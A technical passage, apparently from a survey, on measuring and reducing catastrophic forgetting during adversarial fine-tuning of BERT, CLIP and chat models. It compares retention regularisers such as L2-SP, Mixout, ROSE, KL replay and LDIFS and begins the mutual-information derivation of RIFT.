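Where forgetting occurs in a model depends on the data. When Han and colleagues trained two Pythia models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, freezing all the output embeddings reduced forgetting by only 0.3% and 2.7%, while freezing the feed-forward layers reduced it by 39.7% and 27.9%. A developer can estimate the risk in advance by measuring the share of tokens in a sample of old text that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia-410M, this share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and loss rose by 0.043, 0.080 and 0.657 nats respectively. The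 share ranks datasets for a given model but does not predict the amount of forgetting across models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that the geometry of a base model's output embeddings and final features gave little indication of how much it would forget.

The output layer in Dong and colleagues' classifiers chooses between two or three labels, so fine-tuning never lowers the scores of unused words. This finding therefore doesn't explain why those classifiers forget. It matters more for chat models, whose adversarial training uses the full vocabulary, although safety training in English probably resembles the Alpaca case more than the Korean one.

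### Testing for facts with a new output layer

Researchers can find out what the features still contain by freezing the fine-tuned network and training a new output layer on top of it. Wallat, Singh and Anand did this for each of BERT's 12 layers in *BERTnesia* (2021). They trained the new output layers to fill in blanks in Wikipedia text, then tested them on factual statements such as "The capital of Germany is ___".

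Earlier layers sometimes predicted a fact better than the last layer. For "Rocky Balboa was born in", the tenth layer of pretrained BERT gave the right answer, Philadelphia, but the last layer ranked it 26th. Wallat and colleagues therefore count a fact as forgotten only if some layer of pretrained BERT gets it right and no layer of the fine-tuned model does. They count a fact as gained in the opposite case.

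The table below covers the models fine-tuned on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and on MS MARCO (search queries and 8.8 million web passages). The percentages are averages over four sets of facts, relative to the number that pretrained BERT got right.

| Fine-tuning | Blank-filling loss | Facts forgotten | Facts gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 | – | – |
| Answering questions, SQuAD 1.1 | 2.93 | 55.0% | 15.8% |
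| Answering questions, SQuAD 2 | 2.78 | 53.3% | 18.8% |
| Ranking passages, MS MARCO | 2.06 | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Filling in blanks, MS MARCO | 1.93 | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Filling in blanks, SQuAD | 1.76 | 23.8% | 21.8% |

The question-answering models got worse at filling in blanks and forgot the most facts, so the two kinds of loss are partly related. But the model trained to fill in blanks on MS MARCO got better at that task and still lost 42.3% of its facts. Wallat and colleagues conclude that catastrophic forgetting, by which they mean losing the pretraining skill, cannot explain all the differences in factual knowledge. They suggest that the model has limited capacity for facts and loses those that no longer appear in its training data. The tested facts appeared about 24 times as often per passage in SQuAD as in MS MARCO.

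A developer who measured only the blank-filling loss would have concluded that this model had forgotten nothing. The fact test also has weaknesses. It counts only the top answer, so a small change can make a narrowly wrong answer right or the reverse, and some of the forgetting and gaining may be noise. Each new output layer has about 24 million weights and may itself supply some of the measured ability. Knowing where a film character was born is also probably irrelevant to recognising synonyms in reviews.

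### Linear probes

A linear probe is a much smaller output layer, which can only take weighted sums of the features. Mukhoti and colleagues use it to define forgetting on a dataset D that played no part in fine-tuning:

Δ = A(fine-tuned features, D) − A(pretrained features, D).

A is the test accuracy of a probe trained on D while the rest of the network stays frozen. A negative Δ indicates forgetting, and a positive one means fine-tuning made the features more useful for D.

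The definition calls for a new probe because an old output layer can fail even when the information it needs is still there. Suppose one feature is high for cats and low for dogs, and the old output layer relies on it. If fine-tuning moves this distinction to a different feature, the old output layer can do no better than chance, but a new probe can learn to use the other feature and may do as well as before. The same can happen with CLIP, whose classifier is the set of vectors that its text encoder produces for class names. Fine-tuning only the image encoder can move the image features out of alignment with those vectors.

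When CLIP was fine-tuned in the ordinary way on each of ten image datasets, its average Δ on the other datasets ranged from −1.0 points after training on CIFAR-100, which covers many kinds of objects and animals, to −11.1 points after training on photographs of house numbers. Larger models forgot less in each model family tested.

A probe detects only the loss of information that its task requires. For the film-review classifier, grammar, paraphrase and entailment would be reasonable tasks. Testing a probe only on clean text would not show whether the features shift when a synonym replaces a word, so a developer can also train the probe on clean sentences and test it on versions with substitutions. BERT's summary vector means little before fine-tuning, so the comparison should also include an average of the vectors for individual words.

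### Erased or only moved

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, go further in separating lost information from information that has moved. They trained an image network on one group of classes, then on others, and fitted a linear map from the new features back to the old ones. If h₀(x) is the old feature vector for an image x and h₁(x) is the new one, the map minimises the average of

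‖W h₁(x) + b − h₀(x)‖².

They fitted W and b on training images and applied them to test images. To see which details came back, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a feature vector into many simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these patterns correspond to recognisable visual themes.

Applying the linear map reactivated many patterns that seemed to have disappeared after later training. A more flexible, nonlinear map did not do significantly better. The linear map recovered somewhat less as the network learned more tasks. Filus and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like forgetting is a loss of access rather than complete erasure. However, they tested only image networks, and their criterion for calling a pattern still detectable is very lenient.

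The same map would be easy to fit for BERT. A good fit would show that the pretrained information is still in the features, but not that the classifier uses it. An attacker could still fool a classifier whose output layer ignores a robust feature.

A related test copies the original model's internal activations into the fine-tuned model while it runs and measures how much performance recovers. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this test to look for the layers responsible for forgetting. Han and colleagues list the paper among several studies that disagree about where those layers are, so its finding deserves little weight, although the method does test cause and effect.

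### Single neurons

Examining individual neurons takes the most work and has so far given the least reliable evidence about adversarial fine-tuning. Altinisik and colleagues used this method to explain why small changes to embeddings during training improved BERT's accuracy on new text. For each part of speech, they found the neurons most closely associated with it, listed the words that activated those neurons most strongly, and counted how many of those words were that part of speech.

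| Part of speech | Ordinary training | Embedding changes, loss on the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 2 of 15 | 6 of 10 |
| Comparative adjective | 3 of 9 | 7 of 13 |
| Modal verb | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Past-tense verb | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Colon or semicolon | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Third-person singular verb | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Adverb | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Verb ending in -ing | 10 of 12 | 15 of 15 |

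Over all eight categories, the share of matching words rose from 33 of 71 to 48 of 73. Altinisik and colleagues interpret this as greater specialisation. But the counts are very small, and the share fell in two categories, including past-tense verbs, which went from five matches to none. In a second test, a simple model that used only the ten highest-ranked neurons scored slightly higher after this kind of training (35.3%) than after ordinary training (34.2%).

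For this analysis, Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned separate models to label parts of speech instead of using the film-review classifiers, because a word on its own has no clear sentiment label. The neurons may therefore reflect what BERT learned from the labelling task. The comparison also doesn't include BERT before fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether adversarial training preserved features from pretraining or created new ones.

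### A measuring protocol

No single measure can show that lost features caused a loss of robustness. To test this, a developer should compare at least three kinds of run from the same pretrained weights: ordinary fine-tuning, adversarial fine-tuning, and adversarial fine-tuning with a retention regulariser. Each kind should be repeated with several random seeds, and both adversarial kinds should use the same search for altered inputs and the same weight on robustness.

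Before training, researchers can save a frozen copy of the pretrained model and choose probe tasks that do not use the fine-tuning data. They can then record probe accuracy on clean sentences and on the same sentences with synonym substitutions, repeating the probes with different seeds to find out how much accuracy varies by chance. They can also measure the loss on a fixed sample of Wikipedia text and, if the model generates text, count how often the tokens in that sample appear in the new data.

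At each checkpoint, researchers should record the training loss, clean accuracy, weight distance, probe accuracy, and robust accuracy on both training and held-out reviews. Early results can be informative: *TuneAhead* (2026) reports that the drop in accuracy on an unrelated task after a small number of updates predicts later specialisation surprisingly well. Researchers should also keep the checkpoints after robust accuracy peaks, because early stopping would discard the period when forgetting is likely to be worst.

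After training, researchers should run the full attacks on reviews that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. They should also measure the loss on the Wikipedia sample with both the original word-prediction layer and a retrained one. If retraining removes most of the increase in loss, the information was still in the features. Retraining only the classifier's output layer on adversarial examples, with the features frozen, then tests whether the remaining features can support a more robust classifier.

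| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Probe accuracy falls more in adversarial than in ordinary fine-tuning, held-out robust accuracy falls at the same checkpoints, and the regulariser improves both | Lost features reduced robustness |
| Probe accuracy holds steady, and retraining the output layer restores robust accuracy | The features survived, but the classifier was not using them |
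| Probe accuracy falls but robust accuracy does not | The lost features did not matter for this attack |
| The regulariser improves robust accuracy but not probe accuracy | The regulariser helps in some other way, such as by limiting overfitting, or the probes test the wrong features |
| Training loss stays near that of guessing, and so does clean accuracy | Optimisation failed, and the run says little about forgetting |

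When a regulariser improves both probe accuracy and robustness, the two gains may have separate causes. One control is to tie the model to a frozen network of the same design with random weights, which constrains it in a similar way but supplies nothing learned from language. If this improves robust accuracy as much as tying the model to the pretrained network does, retained features are not the explanation. If only the pretrained network helps, and robust accuracy rises and falls with probe accuracy as the developer varies the regulariser's strength, there is much stronger evidence that the loss of features caused the loss of robustness.

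## Choosing what to hold fixed: weights, outputs or features

A retention regulariser gives training a second aim besides the task, which is to keep the model related to the reference model, the frozen copy from before fine-tuning. Most regularisers do this with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · difference from the reference model.

In adversarial fine-tuning, the task loss combines cross-entropy with a penalty on predictions that change when the wording does. A regulariser adds a second penalty, weighted by λ, on differences between the fine-tuned model and the pretrained one. The developer has to choose λ and decide whether to measure those differences in weights, outputs or features.

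A penalty strong enough to stop all change would also stop the model from becoming robust. Ideally, the developer would hold fixed whatever carries useful knowledge from pretraining and let the rest change.

### Pulling weights back to where they started

Ordinary weight decay adds (α/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero. That is reasonable for a network that starts from small random weights, but in a pretrained network it pulls the weights away from what pretraining found. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed pulling them towards their pretrained values instead. Their penalty, L2-SP (the letters SP stand for "starting point"), is

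Ω(w) = (α/2) ‖w_S − w_S⁰‖² + (β/2) ‖w_N‖².

Here w_S are the weights the network shares with the pretrained one, w_S⁰ are their pretrained values, and w_N are the weights of the new output layer. The new layer has no pretrained values, so it keeps ordinary weight decay. In the film-review classifier, the first term would cover BERT's 110 million weights and the second the classification layer. The pull on each shared weight is proportional to its distance from its pretrained value.

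Li and colleagues found that, on several image-classification tasks, all the penalties that used the pretrained weights as a reference gave higher accuracy on the new task than ordinary weight decay. Their results show that staying near the pretrained weights improves accuracy when labelled examples are scarce. They did not test robustness to attack.

L2-SP penalises changes to all pretrained weights equally, although some weights matter much more than others. A variant multiplies each weight's penalty by its estimated Fisher information, which is large if a small change in that weight would change the model's predictions a lot. The idea comes from elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method for learning tasks in sequence. Estimating the Fisher information requires inputs from the original task, which the developer of a language model often can't access. Li and colleagues recommended plain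 L2-SP as the standard baseline.

### Mixout

Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, keep a model near its pretrained weights without adding a term to the loss. Their method modifies dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Mixout also picks neurons at random, but it temporarily gives their outgoing connections the pretrained weights. If a weight has current value w and pretrained value u, and the probability of a swap is p, the network runs with

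u, with probability p, or u + (w − u)/(1 − p), with probability 1 − p.

Dividing by 1 − p enlarges the change in the weights that are not swapped for their pretrained values, which keeps the average at w. Suppose p is 0.7 and a weight has moved from 0.50 to 0.56. The network uses 0.50 in 70% of cases and 0.50 + 0.06/0.3 = 0.70 in the other 30%, which averages to 0.56. The further a weight moves from its pretrained value, the more the network's behaviour varies from step to step. That variation tends to raise the loss, so training favours weights close to their pretrained values.

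For a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, Lee and colleagues prove that the average loss under Mixout is at least

L(w) + [m·p / (2(1 − p))] · ‖w − u‖²,

where m is a measure of how steeply the bowl curves. The second term has the same form as L2-SP. Its strength rises quickly with p, since p/(1 − p) is 2.3 when p is 0.7 and 9 when p is 0.9. Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped losses, so the proof is only a guide to how Mixout behaves in practice.

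Lee and colleagues tested it on the larger version of BERT, using four tasks with few training examples. They fine-tuned the model 20 times with each method. These are the average scores, on each task's usual measure:

| Method | Entailment (RTE) | Paraphrase (MRPC) | Grammaticality (CoLA) | Similarity (STS-B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and decay towards zero | 56.5 | 83.4 | 38.8 | 82.4 |
| Decay towards pretrained weights, best strength for each task | 57.0 | 86.2 | 48.1 | 89.6 |
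| Mixout, p = 0.8 | 64.0 | 89.0 | 57.9 | 89.4 |

The best single runs differed much less. On grammaticality, the best of 20 scored 63.3 with dropout and 63.8 with Mixout. Most of the average gain came from avoiding runs that failed completely. Seven of the 20 grammaticality runs with dropout did no better than chance, compared with six with decay towards the pretrained weights and one with Mixout at p = 0.7. On a larger set of film-review sentences, where such failures are rare, Mixout combined with decay towards the pretrained weights averaged 93.5, against 93.4 for the usual method.

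Mosbach and colleagues found that such failures come from poor optimisation, so the average BERT results are weaker evidence of retained knowledge than they appear. Lee and colleagues tested retention more directly by pretraining a small network on one collection of handwritten digits and fine-tuning it on another. Its accuracy on the original collection fell from 99.2% to about 72.3% with Mixout, and fell further with dropout.

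### Updating only some of the weights

A developer can also limit drift by updating only some of the weights at each step, as in *ROSE* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). One version of the method runs the same sentence through the model twice with different dropout, measures the disagreement between the two predictions with the KL divergence in both directions, and calculates how sensitive that disagreement is to each weight. It then uses the ordinary classification loss to update only the least sensitive weights, for example the lowest 60%. Jiang and colleagues reason that the sensitive weights are likely to pick up superficial cues, which a small change to the input would disrupt.

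Another version compares the size of each weight's current gradient with a running average of its past gradients, and skips the weights with the most irregular updates. A combined version averages the two decisions, so a weight that passes both tests gets a full update and a weight that passes only one gets half.

Jiang and colleagues tested these methods on RoBERTa with AdvGLUE, a set of adversarial examples for standard language tasks, generated with 14 kinds of attack and then checked by hand. The results below are for the smaller RoBERTa model. The last column averages clean and adversarial accuracy over four tasks.

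| Method | Clean film-review sentences | Adversarial film-review sentences | Four-task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.29% | 24.05% | 56.98% |
| Child-Tuning (updates the weights most informative for the task) | 94.21% | 23.82% | 55.49% |
| FreeLB (adversarial training on embeddings) | 94.89% | 35.81% | 63.34% |
| ROSE, combined version | 94.09% | 39.36% | 65.02% |

Child-Tuning also leaves many weights alone but brought no gain, so the benefit of ROSE must come from which weights it updates. ROSE achieved its gain without searching for adversarial examples, and its advantage over FreeLB also held on the larger RoBERTa model. But AdvGLUE is a fixed set of examples, and Jiang and colleagues avoided automatic attacks because these often produce invalid examples. No attacker therefore searched for weaknesses specific to the ROSE models, and their accuracy under such a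 search could be considerably lower.

ROSE is not strictly a retention regulariser, because it has no reference model and nothing that pulls a weight back towards its pretrained value. A weight that it skips at one step can move at the next, and can be far from that value after thousands of steps. In *ROAST*, Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) combine selective training with adversarial perturbations of the input, aiming to improve several kinds of robustness together, including calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

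### Taking smaller steps

The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, also affects how much a model forgets. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models, each with about a billion weights, on a set of dialogues at a range of learning rates. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates scored worse on six tests of general ability.

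Rofin and colleagues compared the main directions in which each model's internal features varied before and after fine-tuning. They measured the difference as an average angle, which is zero for identical models. At any given training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles.

They explain this by looking along individual updates, where doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the rotation of the features but less than doubles the improvement in the loss. Suppose, for example, that a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the features by 1 degree, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 0.15 and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes three small steps or two large ones. If the rotations add up, the small steps rotate the features by 3 degrees in total and the large ones by 4.

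Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that once the learning rate is low, lowering it further no longer reduces forgetting, and the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The extra steps matter particularly in adversarial fine-tuning, where each update follows a search for an adversarial rewording, so a learning rate ten times lower could mean ten times as many searches.

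Neither study used adversarial training. A low learning rate also slows every change, including those that would make the model robust. Han and colleagues' adjustment to the optimiser, described in the previous section, slows only changes to the output layer.

### Why weight distance is a poor proxy

A network with two weights is enough to show the trouble with measuring difference by weights. Let the network multiply its input by w₁ to get a hidden feature, then multiply that feature by w₂ to get its output:

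h = w₁x and y = w₂h = w₁w₂x.

It starts at (1, 1), so the output equals the input. The table shows what happens when fine-tuning moves it to two other points, for an input of x = 1.

| New weights | Distance from (1, 1) | Hidden feature | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) | 9.04 | changes from 1 to 10 | stays at 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | stays at 1 | changes from 1 to 0 |

The first move is about nine units long and leaves the output unchanged for every input. The second is one unit long and makes the output zero for every input. L2-SP penalises the squared distance, so its penalty is about 82 times larger for the harmless move.

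Weighting by Fisher information does not fix this. At (1, 1), a small change in either weight affects the output equally, so both weights get the same importance and the ratio stays at 82. The estimate describes the network only near its starting point, and (10, 0.1) is far from it. The weights of large networks can also change without changing the outputs. The common ReLU unit passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the outputs the same.

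At (10, 0.1) the loss is sharper than at (1, 1), meaning more sensitive to small changes in the weights. If further training lowers w₂ by 0.1 from (10, 0.1), the output falls to zero, whereas the same change from (1, 1) would lower it by only 10%. Rofin and colleagues studied a larger network in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, and found that runs that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more. A developer who plans to train the model again therefore has some reason to care about how far the weights have moved, even when the outputs have not changed.

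The hidden feature in this example is also misleading. It changes tenfold in the harmless move and not at all in the destructive one, so a penalty on that feature alone would be worse than L2-SP. How well a feature penalty works therefore depends on which layers it covers.

### Holding outputs fixed on old text

Comparing outputs gives the right answer for the two-weight network, and the comparison does not depend on how the network produces those outputs. For a language model, the usual comparison is the KL divergence from the reference model's next-token probabilities to the trained model's. A developer averages this divergence over many positions in some text and adds λ times the average to the loss.

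The text should resemble the data the model learned from before. Using it in this way is called replay. Few developers of open models publish their pretraining data, but a language model can generate text that resembles it. Marek and colleagues tested whether generated text works as well as the real data. They pretrained a 205-million-weight model on educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on mathematical text. A KL penalty reduced forgetting more than any other method they tried, whether the replay text was real or self-generated. LoRA, with no replay, learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

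A simpler form of replay trains the model to predict the next token of the old text, as in pretraining. On text that the reference model generated, this gives the same gradient as the KL penalty on average, but with more noise. Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 60% to "good", 30% to "long" and 10% to "loud" as the next word after "The film was". The KL penalty trains the model to match all three probabilities at once, while next-token training trains it to predict only the word that was sampled.

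Next-token training and the KL penalty have different aims when the replay text comes from a source other than the model itself. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They generated replay text by giving the original model only the marker that begins a document, and it produced openings of medical papers, fairy tales and computer programs. They also tried text from the training data of a different model, OLMo 3. With either text, the KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that it forced the model to learn yet another new distribution, whereas the KL penalty only penalised changes to its predictions.

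Replay cannot increase a model's capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish with penalties of different strengths. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but the smallest models and those pretrained longest failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data. Larger models had enough spare capacity to learn Spanish without forgetting much English.

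These experiments included no attacks, and a model that keeps the same outputs on ordinary text may still behave differently on altered text. To use the method on the film-review classifier, a developer could keep BERT's word-prediction layer alongside the new classification layer and penalise changes in how the model fills in blanks. This would preserve the pretraining skill, and the tests in the previous section could show whether it also preserves the features that resist synonym swaps.

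### Ordinary questions in the training of chat models

Chat models need protection from a simple failure. A model that refuses every request resists every jailbreak, and adversarial training on harmful prompts alone has nothing in its loss to prevent this. Fu and Wang give the standard objective for adversarial training on embeddings as

loss = α · average of log[ p(harmful answer | x + δ) / p(safe answer | x + δ) ] − average of log p(good answer | ordinary question).

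In the first part, x stands for the embeddings of a harmful prompt, and δ is the small change to them that makes the harmful answer most likely. This part of the loss falls as the safe answer becomes more likely than the harmful one. The second part, the utility loss, rises if the model refuses ordinary questions, because it then gives the good answers a low probability. α sets the weight of resistance to jailbreaks relative to everyday usefulness.

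The utility loss trains the model towards the answers in a dataset, whoever wrote them, whereas a KL penalty keeps the model's outputs close to those of a reference model. Marek and colleagues' result with the OLMo text suggests that the utility loss could itself cause forgetting if the answers differ much from what the model would have written. A developer could reduce that risk by having the reference model write the answers, or by replacing the utility loss with a KL penalty on the same questions. Neither change directly protects abilities that the dataset doesn't cover.

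Fu and Wang's own regulariser acts on weights and also uses no reference model. Their theory links robustness to the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. The theory favours values that are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang penalise their variance. Across six language models and six jailbreak attacks, this gave a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than the standard objective.

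### Holding features fixed at several layers

LDIFS, the regulariser that Mukhoti and colleagues designed for CLIP, adds a squared distance between features to the loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ · (1/N) Σ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖².

Here xᵢ is one of the N training images, and Φ₀ and Φ are the feature vectors that the reference model and the trained model compute from it. Each vector joins the features from several evenly spaced layers of the network. The method needs no images besides the fine-tuning data. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite photographs with this method, the model's features also stayed close to the originals on photographs of animals, vehicles and traffic signs.

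Matching only the last layer worked much less well. A likely reason is that satellite photographs are a narrow set of images, and many different networks could produce the same final features for them. Matching the earlier layers as well rules out more of those networks, including ones that process other kinds of image differently from the pretrained network.

The table compares LDIFS with L2-SP on five of the ten tasks. Each entry gives accuracy on the new task, then the average change in probe accuracy on other datasets, in points. In all these runs, Mukhoti and colleagues trained the output layer before the rest of the network. This alone reduces forgetting, by about 2.4 points for house numbers.

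| New task | No regulariser | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 97.50%, −8.73 | 96.54%, −2.11 | 96.95%, −0.29 |
| Satellite photographs | 98.87%, −3.75 | 98.20%, −0.85 | 98.22%, +1.32 |
| Traffic signs | 98.53%, −0.94 | 95.00%, +1.18 | 97.81%, +1.27 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 82.12%, −0.87 | 80.78%, −0.10 | 82.21%, +0.35 |
| Car models | 84.95%, −0.63 | 83.87%, +0.47 | 85.26%, −0.18 |

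LDIFS retained the most on eight of the ten tasks, and L2-SP did better on car models. L2-SP often reduced forgetting but lowered accuracy on the new task, most clearly on traffic signs, where it lost 3.5 points and LDIFS lost 0.7. The advantage of LDIFS was larger when CLIP learned several tasks in a row. After training on house numbers, then everyday objects, then aerial scenes, probe accuracy on house numbers was below its peak by 6.46 points with no regulariser, 4.53 with L2-SP and 0.41 with LDIFS.

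All these results come from image models without adversarial training. Mukhoti and colleagues add that LDIFS can carry over biases and other unwanted behaviour from the reference model. They also chose λ by accuracy on held-out examples of the new task, which does not measure forgetting. (Researchers have since tried LDIFS as a defence against harmful fine-tuning, which a later section covers.)

A squared distance also penalises a change in any individual feature value, which does not suit BERT's summary vector. RIFT instead rewards features that retain information about the pretrained ones, so their values can change.

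A developer who combines a feature penalty with adversarial training must also choose the reference model's input. If both models get the altered review, the penalty trains the model to copy any mistake the alteration causes in the reference model's features. If the reference model gets the original review, the penalty pushes the features of the altered review towards those of the original, which is itself a form of robust training.

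### Outputs and features in the same adversarial training

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an output penalty and a feature penalty to the same adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP. The basic method, TeCoA, trains CLIP's image encoder to classify adversarially altered ImageNet photographs correctly. The alterations change each colour value by at most 1/255, or one step on the usual 256-level scale, which is too little for a person to notice.

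Each penalty has two parts. For outputs, it is

KL(trained, altered ‖ frozen, altered) + KL(trained, altered ‖ trained, clean).

Each pair of words names a model and the image it receives. The first part ties the trained model to the original CLIP, and the second ties the trained model's predictions on an altered image to its predictions on the clean one. The feature penalty has the same structure but uses distances between the encoder's final feature vectors instead of the divergences.

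The table gives average accuracy on 14 datasets not used in the training. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with the same limit of 1/255.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 0.05% | 62.03% |
| TeCoA | 32.17% | 51.35% |
| TeCoA, outputs held | 33.89% | 54.25% |
| TeCoA, features held | 32.94% | 52.31% |
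| TeCoA, both held | 33.88% | 54.22% |

Adversarial fine-tuning lowered CLIP's clean accuracy by 10.7 points. The output penalty recovered 2.9 of these points and the feature penalty about 1.0. Both penalties also raised robust accuracy, so in this case retention and robustness improved together, as Dong and colleagues' argument predicts. Combining the penalties did no better than using the output penalty alone.

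It is still unclear whether outputs are the better thing to hold fixed. Xing and colleagues did not tune the relative strengths of the penalties, so the feature penalty may have been too weak. It also constrained only the final features, and Mukhoti and colleagues had found that insufficient. Each penalty also includes a comparison with the model's own clean predictions or features, so some of the gain may come from consistency rather than retention. In a smaller experiment with both penalties, leaving out that comparison reduced clean accuracy in particular.

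The ranking also changed with the training data. Xing and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million captioned images from the web, training CLIP to match each altered image to its caption, much as in its pretraining.

| Training on web images and captions | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 34.94% | 54.27% |
| Outputs held | 37.40% | 53.86% |
| Features held | 35.01% | 57.50% |
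| Both held | 37.74% | 55.84% |

Here the output penalty improved robustness and slightly reduced clean accuracy, while the feature penalty raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and barely changed robustness. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy web data, since attacks on poorly captioned images can badly distort the features and a feature penalty limits the distortion. Even without a penalty, this training did better than TeCoA on both measures, so keeping the data and loss close to those of pretraining may help as much as a regulariser.

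FARE, which Xing and colleagues included for comparison, trains on features alone, without labels. It finds the alteration that moves an image's features furthest from those of the clean image, then trains the encoder to reduce that distance. It kept clean accuracy at 59.45%, the highest in the comparison, but its robust accuracy was only 20.97%.

### What each choice needs and how it fails

The computing requirements differ mainly in whether the reference model has to run during training. L2-SP and Mixout need only its stored weights, which take about 440 megabytes for the smaller BERT at four bytes per weight. LDIFS has to run the reference model on each training input. If the inputs are fixed, a developer can do this once and save the features. But adversarial fine-tuning produces new alterations at every step, so a penalty that compares both models on altered inputs has to run the reference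 model throughout training.

In the table below, the failures of L2-SP, high learning rates and KL replay appeared in the experiments above. The other entries mostly follow from how the methods work.

| Choice | Reference model | Extra data | Extra memory | If too weak | If too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | Stored weights | None | One copy of the weights | Features drift and the model forgets | Accuracy on the new task falls |
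| Mixout | Stored weights | None | One copy of the weights | Training behaves like ordinary fine-tuning, with more failed runs on small datasets | The model can hardly move from its pretrained weights |
| Selective updating (ROSE) | None | None | A score for each weight | Superficial cues get through | Too few weights change for the model to learn the task |
| Lower learning rate | None | None | None | Features rotate further for the same training loss | Training takes many more steps and may end before the model is robust |
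| KL penalty with replay | Runs on the replay text, or saved predictions | Old, similar or self-generated text | A copy of the weights, or the saved predictions | Severe forgetting | Small or heavily pretrained models fail to learn the new task |
| Utility data | None | Ordinary questions and answers | Little | The model refuses harmless requests and loses abilities | Resistance to jailbreaks falls |
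| LDIFS | Runs on the training inputs | None | A copy of the weights, and features from several layers | Features drift and the model forgets | Features cannot adapt to the task, and weaknesses in the pretrained features remain |

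## How RIFT works, step by step

RIFT adds one term to the adversarial fine-tuning loss. The term stays low as long as a review's new features can still be used to identify the features that the frozen pretrained model computes for the same review, even if the values have changed. Dong and colleagues derive the term from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. The derivation explains most of the design, but other work casts doubt on whether information is what the loss preserves.

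### Features that predict the label and the old features

Each review x has a label y. The model being trained computes features s = Fₛ(x), and frozen BERT computes features t = Fₜ(x). Both s and t consist of the 768 numbers at the marker that opens the input. When x is a random review, s, t and y are random variables, written S, T and Y.

Mutual information is a difference in uncertainty:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A | B).

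H(A) is the entropy of A, a measure of how uncertain A is, and H(A | B) is the average entropy of A that remains once B is known. Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If half of all reviews are positive, the entropy of the label, H(Y), is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The mutual information between the features and the label then ranges from 0, if they are unrelated, to 0.69 nats, if the features always reveal the label.

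RIFT's goal is to maximise I(S; Y, T), the mutual information between the trained features and the pair formed by the label and the pretrained features. Subtracting and adding H(S | Y) splits this into two parts:

I(S; Y, T) = [H(S) − H(S | Y)] + [H(S | Y) − H(S | Y, T)] = I(S;Y) + I(S;T | Y).

I(S;Y) measures how much information the trained features contain about the label. I(S;T | Y) measures how much information the two models' features share among reviews with the same label. For example, frozen BERT's features distinguish a positive review of a musical from a positive review of a war film, even though both have the same label. I(S;T | Y) is higher if the trained features still distinguish them too.

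Computing either part exactly would require the true probability distribution of vectors with 768 numbers, which is unknown. Dong and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound on each part, a quantity that never exceeds the mutual information and can be estimated from examples.

### From the label to cross-entropy

Let p(y | s) be the true probability of a label given the features, and q(y | s) the probability that the classifier gives it. Then

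I(S;Y) = H(Y) − E[−log q(y | s)] + E[KL( p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s) )].

The KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

I(S;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

H(Y) depends only on the data, so training can raise the bound only by lowering the cross-entropy, as ordinary fine-tuning already does. If a classifier's average cross-entropy on balanced reviews is 0.20 nats, its features carry at least 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49 nats of information about the label. They may carry more information that the classifier doesn't use.

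In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) attribute this kind of bound to Barber and Agakov (2003). They point out that one often can't evaluate the bound because the entropy of the data is unknown. This isn't a problem for a label with two or three values.

For robustness, Dong and colleagues add the KL penalty from adversarial fine-tuning, which does not follow from the information goal.

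### From the old features to a matching test

The bound on I(S;T | Y) comes from a matching test. The training program takes N reviews with the same label and computes both models' features for each. Given the trained features sᵢ of one review, it then has to pick out that review's pretrained features tᵢ from the N candidates t₁ to t_N. A score function f rates each possible pair, and the contrastive loss is

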